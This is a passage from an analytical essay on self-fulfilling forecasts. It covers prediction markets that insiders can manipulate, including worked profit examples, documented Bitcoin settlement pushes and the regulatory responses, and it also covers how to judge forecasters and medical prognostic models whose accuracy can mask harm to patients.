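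A small change to the case makes accuracy look like an even worse guide. Suppose that the chance of success is 20 percent plus six tenths of his confidence. Only a confidence of 50 percent now matches the chance that it produces, and his expected squared error there is 0.25. If he is certain of success, his chance is 80 percent, and if he is certain of failure, it is 20 percent. His expected squared error is 0.20 in both cases, the lowest possible. Yet if he worked out the chance, he would have to admit that he was overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. Greaves's case has divided philosophers partly because the belief with the lowest expected error is normally also the one that matches the chance.

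When confidence has only a slight effect on the chance, the belief that matches the chance it produces and the belief with the lowest expected error nearly agree. If the chance is 70 percent plus a tenth of the person's confidence, the first is about 78 percent and the second about 81 percent. Few people could tell which of the two they held. No one can adopt a belief just by noticing that it would be useful. Remembering earlier leaps, looking at his footing and not thinking about the drop may help James's climber more than trying to raise his estimate.

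### What to make of people's statements about their own future acts

Someone who says "we will open the factory in June" may be stating an intention, making a prediction or both. One way to tell is to ask why. A manager who answers that the company needs the extra capacity by summer is stating an intention, because she is giving a reason to open the factory then. If she answers that the builders are ahead of schedule and the machines have arrived, she is making a prediction, because she is giving evidence that it will open then. Anscombe's shopping list suggests also asking what the company would do if it fell behind. June is an intention if the company would hire more builders to meet the date, and closer to a prediction if it would just announce August instead.

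A stated intention is good evidence when the act is easy and depends only on the person who stated it. Ana's "I'm going hiking" at nine on Saturday morning is better evidence than any statistic about her Saturdays. When the act is difficult, an outsider should estimate separately how likely the people are to keep trying and how often those who keep trying succeed. Suppose the company is 90 percent likely to keep working towards June, and 40 percent of companies that do so open a factory on time. The outsider's forecast should be 36 percent, however sincere the announcement was. Setting the June date may still have helped if the builders would have been slower without it. The same two estimates are needed for target dates that AI companies set for themselves.

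When someone has not yet decided, it is usually better to ask which considerations would decide the question, and what they expect to happen under each choice, than to ask what they will do. People can also be wrong about their own state of mind. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that we are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own credences, utilities and even the acts available to us. If so, a friend who has watched Ana choose for years may sometimes know better than she does what she will do.

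An organisation can forecast its own decision while making it, because its analysts can estimate what the board will decide while the board deliberates. If the board then reads the estimate, the forecast reaches the few people who can make it true or false.

The arguments for the crowding-out thesis don't rule out an outsider forecasting a choice, as long as the person choosing doesn't respond to the forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 percent accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. If Bob learns that the machine has given an act a probability of 50 percent or more, he doesn't do it, and if the machine has given it less than 50 percent, he does. This is what Harel calls a vicious reaction, and no figure the machine shows Bob will be accurate. But researchers who know his rule can show him 80 percent and privately predict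 that he will refuse, and they can keep being right as long as he sees only the machine's forecast.

Most people are less contrary than Bob, and some will try to make a forecast about themselves come true, especially if they have money on the result, like traders who bet on their own actions.

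## Betting on an outcome you can influence

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract pays out if a software company releases a new product by 30 June, and trades at $0.20. Someone who thinks the release has a 30 percent chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying, while someone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance expects to gain the same amount by selling. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until neither side wants to trade more, so people usually read a price of $0.20 as a 20 percent chance.

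Reading the market price as a probability is approximate at best. A supplier who would lose money if the product came out late might bet on a delay as insurance, whatever she thinks the chance is. This reading also assumes that traders may know more than other people about the event but have no direct control over it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, describe this as the usual assumption and point out that it often fails for the people whose knowledge makes the market useful. A congressional staffer may know how a vote will go and also be able to influence it. An engineer at the software company has a good idea of when the product will be ready and can also delay it.

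### Knowing, misleading and acting

The engineer could profit from his position in three ways:

- *Insider trading*: he learns that the product is nearly ready and buys contracts before anyone else finds out. The price moves towards the truth, and the release date stays the same.
- *Price manipulation*: he buys contracts to make the release look likely, perhaps because he owns shares in the company. The price becomes misleading, and the release date again stays the same, at least at first.
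- *Outcome manipulation*: he buys contracts and then brings the release forward, or bets against the release and finds a reason to postpone it.

Only outcome manipulation directly affects whether a forecast comes true, but a manipulated price can do so indirectly by influencing the people who read it. If a trader pushes the price of a contract on a bank's failure from $0.05 to $0.60, depositors who take the price for an informed estimate may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail, as the bank in Merton's example did after a rumour.

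How long a false price lasts therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, found signs that one large trader had manipulated prices in a prediction market, and considered possible motives. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices themselves in a large field experiment. Their model predicts that other traders will partly undo a push, because they can expect to profit by selling when somebody has raised a price for no reason. But a later version of *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) reports that the pushed prices, especially those in markets with few traders and little volume, persisted for 60 days, which is much longer than a depositor needs to withdraw money.

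*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) analyses a trader who also gains outside the market if the price moves in the direction she wants. If everybody knows that she has this incentive, the price can often still reveal everything she knows, because she makes a costly trade to gain the other traders' trust.

Suppose, for illustration, that overstating the chance of a release costs the engineer, on average, $600 times the square of the overstatement, and that convincing other traders he has good news is worth $100 to him. If his news is good and he thinks the chance is 60 percent, moving the price to $0.90 costs him $54. If his news is bad and he thinks the chance is 40 percent, the same move costs him $150. He will move the price to $0.90 only if his news is good, so the other traders can believe that it is.

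Chen and colleagues find that the trader can't establish trust in this way, and the price loses information, when the others are unsure whether he has an outside incentive and the incentive is large enough. In a later journal version, Chen and Gao, with the same co-authors, note that information can also be lost when everybody knows about the incentive, if the trader sets the same price whatever he has learned. They argue that this is a less natural way to play.

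### When it pays to change the outcome

Suppose the engineer can hire outside help for $3,000, which would guarantee the release by 30 June. He buys 10,000 contracts at $0.20 for $2,000, hires the help, and collects $10,000. His profit is $5,000. If only 1,000 contracts were on offer, he would pay $200 and collect $1,000. That $800 gain would not cover the cost of the help, so he would not hire it.

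In general, his profit is

number of contracts × (chance after the act − price) − cost of the act

If a contract costs $0.20 and pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor who spends $3,000 to make the event certain profits only if he can buy more than 3,750 contracts. In the table, one or two of these conditions change at a time.

| Invented case | Gain before the cost of the act | Cost of the act | Profit |
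|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 contracts at $0.20, release certain | $8,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Only 1,000 contracts on offer | $800 | $3,000 | −$2,200 |
| Price is $0.80 | $2,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| Help raises the chance only to 50% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 contracts, but the act costs $10 | $800 | $10 | $790 |

A market is therefore most vulnerable when traders can buy many contracts, the price is far below what the contracts would be worth after the act, the act costs little, and one person or a few people can change the result. A voter in a large election has almost no such influence. If her vote raised a candidate's chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would add 10 cents to the total value of 10,000 contracts that each pay $1.

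A high price gives no protection, because traders can also bet against the event. If the release contract trades at $0.80, a bet on a late release costs about $0.20. Delaying a product is usually easier than finishing it early, and one engineer may be able to delay it by reporting a serious bug on 29 June. A colleague who has bet on the release then has a reason to work late and fix the bug. Their efforts partly cancel, but they waste each other's time.

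Once someone has bought contracts, the price they paid shouldn't affect whether they try to change the outcome. Suppose the engineer bought 10,000 contracts at $0.90 when the project was going well, and the chance of success has since fallen to 20 percent. His contracts are now worth about $2,000. Hiring help for $3,000 would make them worth $10,000, so he has a good reason to do it, even though planning from the start to buy at $0.90 and pay for help would have meant losing $2,000.

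Someone who can change the outcome can profit more in a deeper market, because each purchase raises the price less. Suppose that every 1,000 contracts the engineer buys add $0.04 to the price, so that he can buy 20,000 before it reaches $1. He pays an average of $0.60 each, or $12,000 in total, and gains $8,000 before paying for the help. In a market a tenth as deep, the price reaches $1 after 2,000 contracts and he gains only $800. Economists usually like deep markets because a price is harder to push when many people are ready to trade against the push, but those people are also the source of the engineer's profit.

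The engineer also makes it hard to find a correct price. In the simple case where he can buy exactly 10,000 contracts at the posted price, he buys and hires the help if the price is below $0.70, which makes the release certain. Above $0.70 he does nothing, and the chance of a release stays at 20 percent. Every price below $1 is therefore wrong except possibly $0.70, where he is indifferent. That price is right on average if he acts five times in eight, because 20 percent plus five eighths of the remaining 80 percent is 70 percent. Even then, an ordinary buyer pays $0.70 for a contract worth $0.20 whenever the engineer stays out.

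### Models of traders who decide the result

Chakraborty and Das give the fullest model of this situation in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. Alice and Bob each receive a private hint, good or bad, about something such as the quality of a teacher. They trade a contract in turn, and then each votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Bob may not turn up to trade, in which case he votes according to his hint.

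They trade with an automatic market maker that uses a *market scoring rule*. Each trader replaces the current price with a new one and, once the result is known, receives

(result − old price)² − (result − new price)²

This quadratic rule, one of several versions, rewards a trader who moves the price closer to the result and charges one who moves it further away.

Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and Alice raises it to 0.9. She will now vote 1, since a higher result pays her more. If Bob also votes 1, he can move the price to 1 and earn (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If he votes 0, the result is 0.5, and he can move the price back to 0.5 and earn (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, so he votes 0. If Alice had stopped at 0.75, Bob would have earned 0.0625 either way, and in equilibrium he votes 1. So she stops at 0.75, both vote 1, and she earns 75 percent of the total profit.

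The last price in this case is 1 and the result is 1, so the forecast is perfect. But Bob votes 1 whatever his hint was, so the prices reveal very little about the teacher. Alice's price shows only whether she thought Bob's hint was more likely to be good or bad.

When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to guess how he will vote, and her price is her honest estimate of the result. Other people can usually work out her hint from that price. However, Bob's trading has to be surprisingly unlikely. If Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that his hint is good, the quadratic rule gives an honest price only if the chance that he stays away is above about 95 percent.

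That figure depends on a simplified model in which voting is free and neither trader minds misjudging the teacher. Real students may care about giving a fair rating, which would discourage them from voting dishonestly. The market maker in the model also accepts any trade, though it loses money whenever Alice and Bob coordinate. Chakraborty and Das designed the model to capture their earlier experiments, in which students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors. They also sketch a version with additional voters who do not trade, and the same two kinds of equilibrium appear.

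Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, asked how to pay forecasters so that none of them gains by causing harm. Their examples are a market on terrorist attacks, which might reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product release, which might reward sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody a reason to act against the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecast.

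Suppose the software company runs an internal market with the quadratic rule and pays $100 for each point. An employee who lowers the price from 0.8 to 0.2 gains $60 if the release is late and loses $60 if it is on time, so he is $120 better off with a delay. The company can remove the temptation by promising him at least $120 if the release is on time. This bonus does not depend on what he forecasts, so he still does best by forecasting honestly.

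But the company has to make the promise to everyone who could cause a delay, and it does not know in advance how far each will lower the price. To be safe, it would have to offer each person $200, the gap if someone lowered the price from 1 to 0. For ten employees that comes to $2,000, while the market itself, starting at 0.8, can cost at most $64. Shi and colleagues show that a similar increase is unavoidable in the worst case, where a principal-aligned mechanism with n participants can cost on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the problem.

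Their approach works best where one organisation knows what it wants. The company wants the release, so it should not mind if the market leads someone to work harder. A public exchange has thousands of traders and no principal to decide which acts are undesirable or to pay everyone to refrain from them.

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, dealt with a worker whose score depends on how accurately a manager predicts when the worker will finish. If the score rewards only accuracy, a worker who could finish in 10 days can help to produce a forecast of 12, finish on day 12, and get full marks. They found a family of scores that avoids this. If no task can take more than 20 days, one member of the family is

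(20 − actual days)² − (predicted days − actual days)²

Predicting 12 days and taking 12 now scores 64, while predicting 10 and taking 10 scores 100. If a worker who predicted 10 gets lucky and can finish on day 9, doing so scores 120. The honest average is still the best prediction, because the first part of the score does not depend on the prediction. Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker has no private reason to slack, so the score only has to avoid creating one. A bet on an exchange can create a reason to slack that is much stronger than a bonus at work.

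### Spoken words and five-minute prices

In mention markets, people bet on which words will be said during an event, and a speaker can change the outcome with almost no effort. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

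Armstrong would not have needed to hold a contract to do this, and $84,000 is a small sum for the head of a large company, though it would matter more to an assistant who drafts the remarks. The example also shows that a market can change an outcome even when no one influences that outcome for profit. If he read the list because people were betting on those words, the bets that he would say them helped cause him to say them.

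The best-documented case of 2026 involved much more money. On 12 February Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds and so push the price to the side that paid. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. They found that:

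- Net buying or selling in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent.
- In the roughly 6 percent of windows where the contract was close to even, so that a small push could decide it, the rise was 3.9 times as large as in the others.
- About a quarter of the price movement in these close windows reversed within ten seconds. A movement caused by real news should have lasted.

They then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. When late trading in these windows went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100 percent chance just before the close, that side lost 34 percent of the time. In normal windows such a side lost 1 percent of the time. This contrast exaggerates the effect of deliberate pushes and is weaker evidence of intent than the reversals, because the researchers had chosen these windows for heavy late trading,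 and heavy selling lowers a price whatever the sellers' motive.

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could also estimate who profited. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that gained $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months and broke even in the rest. Small traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. Because the researchers chose the accounts by their profits, some of the account holders may only have been lucky.

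In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From 14 August it averaged over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push could move the result by only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts, identified in the same way, had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. A group chosen for its luck would also stop winning, so the drop in profits proves little by itself. But luck does not explain why the late surge in trading on Binance largely disappeared when the settlement rule changed.

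The traders changed Bitcoin's price at the moment the contract measured it but hardly changed what Bitcoin was worth, much as extra patrols can change the number of recorded crimes more than the number of crimes. Every contract depends on such a measurement, so a trader can also target whoever reports the result. On the platform Augur, people called reporters vote on what happened. Their votes determine which contracts pay, and they can bet on the same contracts. Chakraborty and Das compare this to their model of Alice and Bob. Even a contract on an earthquake, which no trader can cause, is open to manipulation if a few people who hold it can decide whether to report one.

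Contracts on AI models would share the weaknesses of the invented release contract. Suppose one pays out if a company releases its next model by the end of the month. A few executives choose the date, dozens of employees know it, and moving the launch from the 30th to the 1st may make almost no difference to the company. A contract on which company leads a public leaderboard on a given day has a similar problem, because a company with a stronger model in reserve can decide the result by choosing when to submit it. The price of either contract may be a good forecast, but it is mostly a forecast of what a few people will choose, and some of those people can see the price.

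### The rules in late 2026

American law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026. Exchanges usually certify for themselves that a new contract meets the standard and then list it. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the CFTC told exchanges that bets on whether someone will say certain words, interact with a particular person or attend an event carry heightened risks of manipulation. Exchanges must address those risks before listing such bets.

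According to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026), traders may face discipline, liability or even criminal conviction for misusing confidential information in breach of a duty, trying to influence the event, or making misleading statements that affect the price. It adds that some exchanges ban insider trading that federal authorities may not be able to pursue. An engineer who trades on inside knowledge might therefore lose his account without having committed an offence.

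The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026) reports that three former CFTC commissioners discussed the gaps in November. Dan Berkovitz said exchanges need rules against insider trading and manipulation, as well as limits on trading by employees of the organisations involved and by people who can influence the result. Christy Goldsmith Romero wanted the CFTC to explain more clearly what exchanges are certifying. Brian Quintenz, who sits on Kalshi's board, agreed that more guidance would help, since whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation is a judgement call.

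Quintenz also argued that the stock market has far more insider trading cases, and that insider trading is simply easier to see in prediction markets. The stock market is much larger, so the number of cases does not show which market has the higher rate. He may be right about visibility, since anyone could hear Armstrong read out his list.

On 3 December the CFTC proposed a 226-page rule for exchanges that deal directly with retail traders. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) says the proposal covers deceptive marketing, promoters who hide their ties to a platform, and the protection of customers' money. Those provisions would not stop anyone from betting on an outcome they control. The CFTC presents the rule as a supplement to its other work on prediction markets. The agency is also in dispute with the states,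 which say that many event contracts are illegal gambling, and the Supreme Court may have to decide who regulates them.

### Do the prices still inform, and what would help?

Dai and colleagues summarise a good deal of research that supports prediction markets. In these studies, prices forecast events about as well as experts, traders in laboratory markets discounted the orders of known manipulators, and documented attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly. A manipulator can even improve accuracy, because trading at a bad price makes it more profitable for informed people to trade.

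Most of this concerns people who push prices and does not apply to people who change outcomes. If a buyer pushes up the price of a bet on a release, informed traders can correct it when nobody is working on the release, but not when the buyer is about to make it happen, because he is right that it will.

Manipulating the outcome may leave the price accurate, or even make it more so. If the engineer buys 10,000 contracts in May and then hires help, the price rises in May and the product comes out in June. That price is useful to someone who only needs to know when to expect the product, but it misleads someone who wants to know how the project was going before anybody bet on it. Manipulation can also come too late for the price to be much use to anyone. In the suspicious Bitcoin windows, traders pushed Bitcoin's price so late that a contract trading at $0.95 could lose a few seconds afterwards.

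*Position limits* cap how many contracts one person may hold. A limit of 3,000 would deter the engineer, who needs more than 3,750 to profit. But an exchange rarely knows what an act would cost, and no limit works when the act is free. Ten friends could also get around the limit by holding 3,000 contracts each. A low limit discourages honest research too, because a trader who spends $1,000 researching the project needs to buy enough contracts to earn it back.

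Berkovitz suggests *excluding participants* who can affect the result. This would bar the engineer from betting, though he could still tell his brother what to buy. It would also exclude some well-informed traders, since the power to affect an outcome is sometimes what gives traders their better information, as Chakraborty and Das observe. For the Bitcoin contract, there is no fixed group to exclude, because anyone with enough money could push the price.

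*Choosing a better question* has the strongest evidence behind it. Averaging the price over 60 seconds largely ended the pushes at Polymarket. A longer contract also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but trading at its close rose by only about 7 percent and the price did not reverse.

The same idea could help with bets on spoken words. Instead of asking whether one chief executive will say "blockchain", an exchange could offer a contract that pays 5 cents for each of 20 large companies whose chief executive says it on the next earnings call. Each executive could then change the payout by only 5 cents per contract, or $500 for someone holding 10,000 contracts. The payout should be proportional to the count. If the contract instead paid $1 only if at least ten executives said the word, then with nine already counted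 and one call left, the last executive would control the full $1.

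## Judging a forecaster after the outcome is known

A prediction market pays the same to a trader who caused an event as to one who foresaw it. Most other ways of judging forecasters have the same defect, because they compare the forecast with the outcome regardless of how the outcome came about. Merton expected prophets to cite events as proof that they had been right, and thought they could fool themselves too, since spurious evidence "often creates a genuine belief". For example, an editor whose story caused a run on a sound bank might sincerely take the run as evidence that the paper had good sources.

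The opposite mistake is to blame a forecaster for a warning that worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. When the hospital later compares the warnings with what happened, the model seems to exaggerate the risk. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model looks, so doctors may stop trusting it while it is still helping their patients.

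### How much a success proves

Kopec uses a *likelihood ratio* to measure what evidence a successful forecast provides about the hypothesis behind it. The ratio is the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The outcome supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

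His example is an election with three voters, A, B and C, and two candidates, X and Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. If the analyst says nothing, each voter tosses a coin. When A votes for X, X loses only if B and C both vote for Y, so X has a 3/4 chance of winning. When A votes for Y, X needs both of the other votes and has a 1/4 chance. A win for X therefore favours the hypothesis by 3/4 ÷ 1/4, or 3 to 1. Someone who had thought A equally likely to vote either way should now be 75 percent confident that A voted for X.

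Now the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker. B decides to vote for X because of it, while A and C toss their coins as before.

1. If A votes for X, X has two votes out of three and is certain to win, so the probability is 1.
2. If A votes for Y, the votes of A and B cancel out and C's coin decides, so the probability is 1/2.
3. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2.

A win for X still supports the hypothesis, but less strongly, because X can now win more easily without A's vote. Kopec gives two other ways the voters might react, and the last row of the table adds a case in which the announcement determines the result.

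| Effect of the announcement | X's chance if A votes for X | X's chance if A votes for Y | Ratio | X's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/2 |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 |
| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 5/8 |
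| B and C both vote for X, whatever A does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the ratio is 3/4, a correct prediction makes the analyst's reason for it less likely to be true. A defeat for X would prove the hypothesis in that case, since X can lose only if A votes for X and the other two coins both favour Y. The size of the announcement's effect also does not show which way to adjust. The announcement helps X least when the ratio is 4.

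When publishing a forecast guarantees the event, the likelihood ratio is 1, because the event is certain whether the hypothesis is true or false. Kopec describes an economist with worthless theories whose published forecast of a bank's collapse sets off the run that ruins it. The customers would have done the same if the theories had been excellent, so the collapse is no evidence for or against them.

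### Is the correction easy?

According to Kopec, the prevailing view among philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s was that spurious confirmation and disconfirmation were minor problems or easy to avoid. Grünbaum, in his *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, credited Buck with showing how social scientists can cope with them. Kopec thinks philosophers reached this view too soon, because they had defined reflexive predictions too narrowly. A judge can disregard the result if publication is enough to settle the outcome, but when publication only changes the odds, as in the three-voter election, no single correction works for every case.

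Cejka (2022) replies in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias* that the difficulty is technical, because reflexivity is another kind of statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove. The three-voter election partly supports him, since anyone who knows how each voter reacted can work out the correct ratio. Kopec also expects that better models could include the reaction once researchers understand it.

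Judges often don't know how people reacted, though. Someone who thought Kopec's three reactions equally likely would put the chance of a win for X at 11/12 if A votes for X and 7/12 if A votes for Y. The ratio of these chances is about 1.6, so the success is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the analyst might claim. To judge the forecast better, a statistician would normally want many similar forecasts, some unpublished, and a single election does not provide them.

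Kopec leaves probabilistic forecasts for later work, and suggests that evaluating them would have to involve scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared error. The Brier score alone can't distinguish foreseeing an event from influencing it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to an event that always had a 90 percent chance, and another's announcement of 90 percent raises the chance from 50 to 90. Both have an expected score of 0.09.

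### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues examine models whose predictions of patients' outcomes influence who gets treatment. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

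Researchers usually check such a model by its *discrimination*, or how well it ranks patients. The common measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months, and the AUC is 0.60. When the hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours, 60 and 20 are alive, and the AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

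Whether a rise in the AUC is good or bad news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Patients the hospital now treats | Patients it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Those likely to do well | no one | benefit | harm |
| Those at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Those at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

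The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row resembles the sepsis warnings, where a falling AUC may mean the treatment is working. A hospital that treats AUC as a measure of a model's usefulness would keep the harmful model and drop the useful one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Using the model then changes treatment for only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so they cannot say how often this happens in hospitals. However, doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients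 with a poor outlook, and this kind of use carries the risk.

Checking *calibration* would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. In the invented figures, only 20 percent of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it has made no difference to patients, because either treatment did not change or it changed only where treatment had no effect. Perfect calibration in use is therefore a poor goal for a model meant to improve decisions.

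Retraining can make the error worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model estimates a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. When the developers update the model with data that include such deaths, its estimate for similar patients falls to zero.

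*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens 2024) explains why hospitals find such errors hard to notice. Suppose doctors predict a poor outcome for two patients in comas and withdraw life support, and both die. One would have died anyway, but the other would have recovered. Their records look the same afterwards, and nothing in them shows that the second prediction was a mistake. In Kopec's terms, withdrawing life support makes death nearly certain whether or not the prognosis was sound, so the ratio is close to 1. Mertens adds that doctors may understand this and still have to decide, because waiting has drawbacks for the patient and for others who need the bed.

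Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to measure changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead of relying on predictive accuracy. They think the best evidence comes from a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or teams can see the model's predictions and compare the two groups' patient outcomes. Comparing the same hospital before and after it adopts the model is easier, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

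### Ways to make a forecast easier to judge

A *sealed forecast* is lodged with someone who opens it only after the outcome, so it has no audience to influence and the ordinary score is fair. The custodian has to open every sealed forecast, or the forecaster could lodge ten different ones and reveal only the correct one. As with Armstrong's sealed answers, nobody can use the warning in time. Sealing also doesn't test whether the forecaster can anticipate a reaction to the forecast.

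Harel's distinction between a theory and its predictions suggests a compromise. A forecaster could publish the predictions that people need, seal others from the same theory, and let judges assess the theory by the sealed ones. The sealed predictions must concern outcomes that the published ones don't affect. In the invented wheat case, a sealed forecast of the barley price would be no use if growers had switched from wheat to barley.

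*Conditional forecasts*, such as the invented economist's forecast of a price of 160 if growers plant as usual and some forecasts of AI timelines, can stay public. But when people respond to the forecast, the judge has to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. In the wheat case, growers planted 6 percent less and the price was 184. If each 1 percent off the harvest adds between 3 and 5 to the price, the price without the reaction would have been between 154 and 166, so the forecast passes under the rule "within 10 of 160". If the economist supplied that range of 3 to 5, though, she is partly judging her own forecast. A forecaster who has not said in advance how to measure the response can also blame any miss on it.

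Medicine has a version of this called *prediction under intervention*, which estimates how a patient would fare under a stated treatment. It avoids treating the effect of a doctor's response as a model error. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it needs detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary hospital records, researchers must assume they have accounted for every important difference between patients who got the treatment and those who did not.

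The economist could also *state the response she expects*. With the smooth reaction described earlier, she would announce that growers will plant about 4 percent less wheat and that the price will be 175. Judges can then check both figures. If the price is 175 but planting has not changed, something else, perhaps an export ban, raised the price, and she deserves little credit for the match. However, she has to predict the growers' reaction, and announcing her prediction may change it.

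Judges can also *score the reasoning or the intermediate steps*. The wheat forecast depends on estimates of grain stocks, foreign demand and what growers intended to plant before they read the bulletin, and judges can check all of these without knowing the final price. For hospitals, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If they nearly always follow it, the model may look inaccurate because the advice is working. Collecting these records takes time and money. Scoring an argument also takes expert judgement, and a fluent explanation may lead judges to score a forecast too highly.

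### Deciding how much credit to give

A judge who has only the published forecast, the outcome and some knowledge of the audience can proceed as follows:

1. Apply the resolution rule, and find out whether anyone who could affect the outcome saw the forecast or acted on it.
2. Find out what those people did differently. If they did nothing differently, score the forecast in the ordinary way. A false forecast needs this check too, since people may have moved towards it without making it true, as in Lowe's imagined free-rider experiment.
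3. Choose a rival hypothesis, for instance that the forecaster exaggerates. Estimate how probable the outcome was, given the reaction, if the forecaster's method is sound and if the rival is true, and divide the first figure by the second.
4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible sizes of the reaction. If the ratio stays well above 1, give credit, and if it stays well below 1, give blame. If it moves from one side to the other, the outcome can't settle the matter, and the judge needs sealed forecasts, intermediate steps or a trial.
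5. Consider separately whether publishing the forecast did any good. A warning can deserve thanks even if its figure was wrong.

This example applies the procedure to the sepsis model, using invented figures. The model gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of low blood pressure. Doctors give all of them extra treatment, and 15 develop it. By ordinary scoring, the model greatly overestimated the risk. The rival hypothesis is that the true risk without the extra treatment was only 20 percent.

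If the treatment prevents 60 percent of cases, we should expect 16 cases if the model is sound and 8 if the rival is. Assuming the patients' outcomes are independent, the 15 observed cases favour the model by about 14 to 1. If the treatment prevents only 25 percent of cases, the expected numbers are 30 and 15, and the same result favours the rival by about 450 to 1. Judging the model therefore requires knowing how well fluids and hydrocortisone work, which we cannot learn from the model's record alone. A trial in which some doctors could not see the warnings would help. If about 40 in every 100 of their high-risk patients developed low blood pressure under the usual care, the model's figure was right, and the warnings were preventing about 25 cases in every 100.

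## How far forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines depend on their audience

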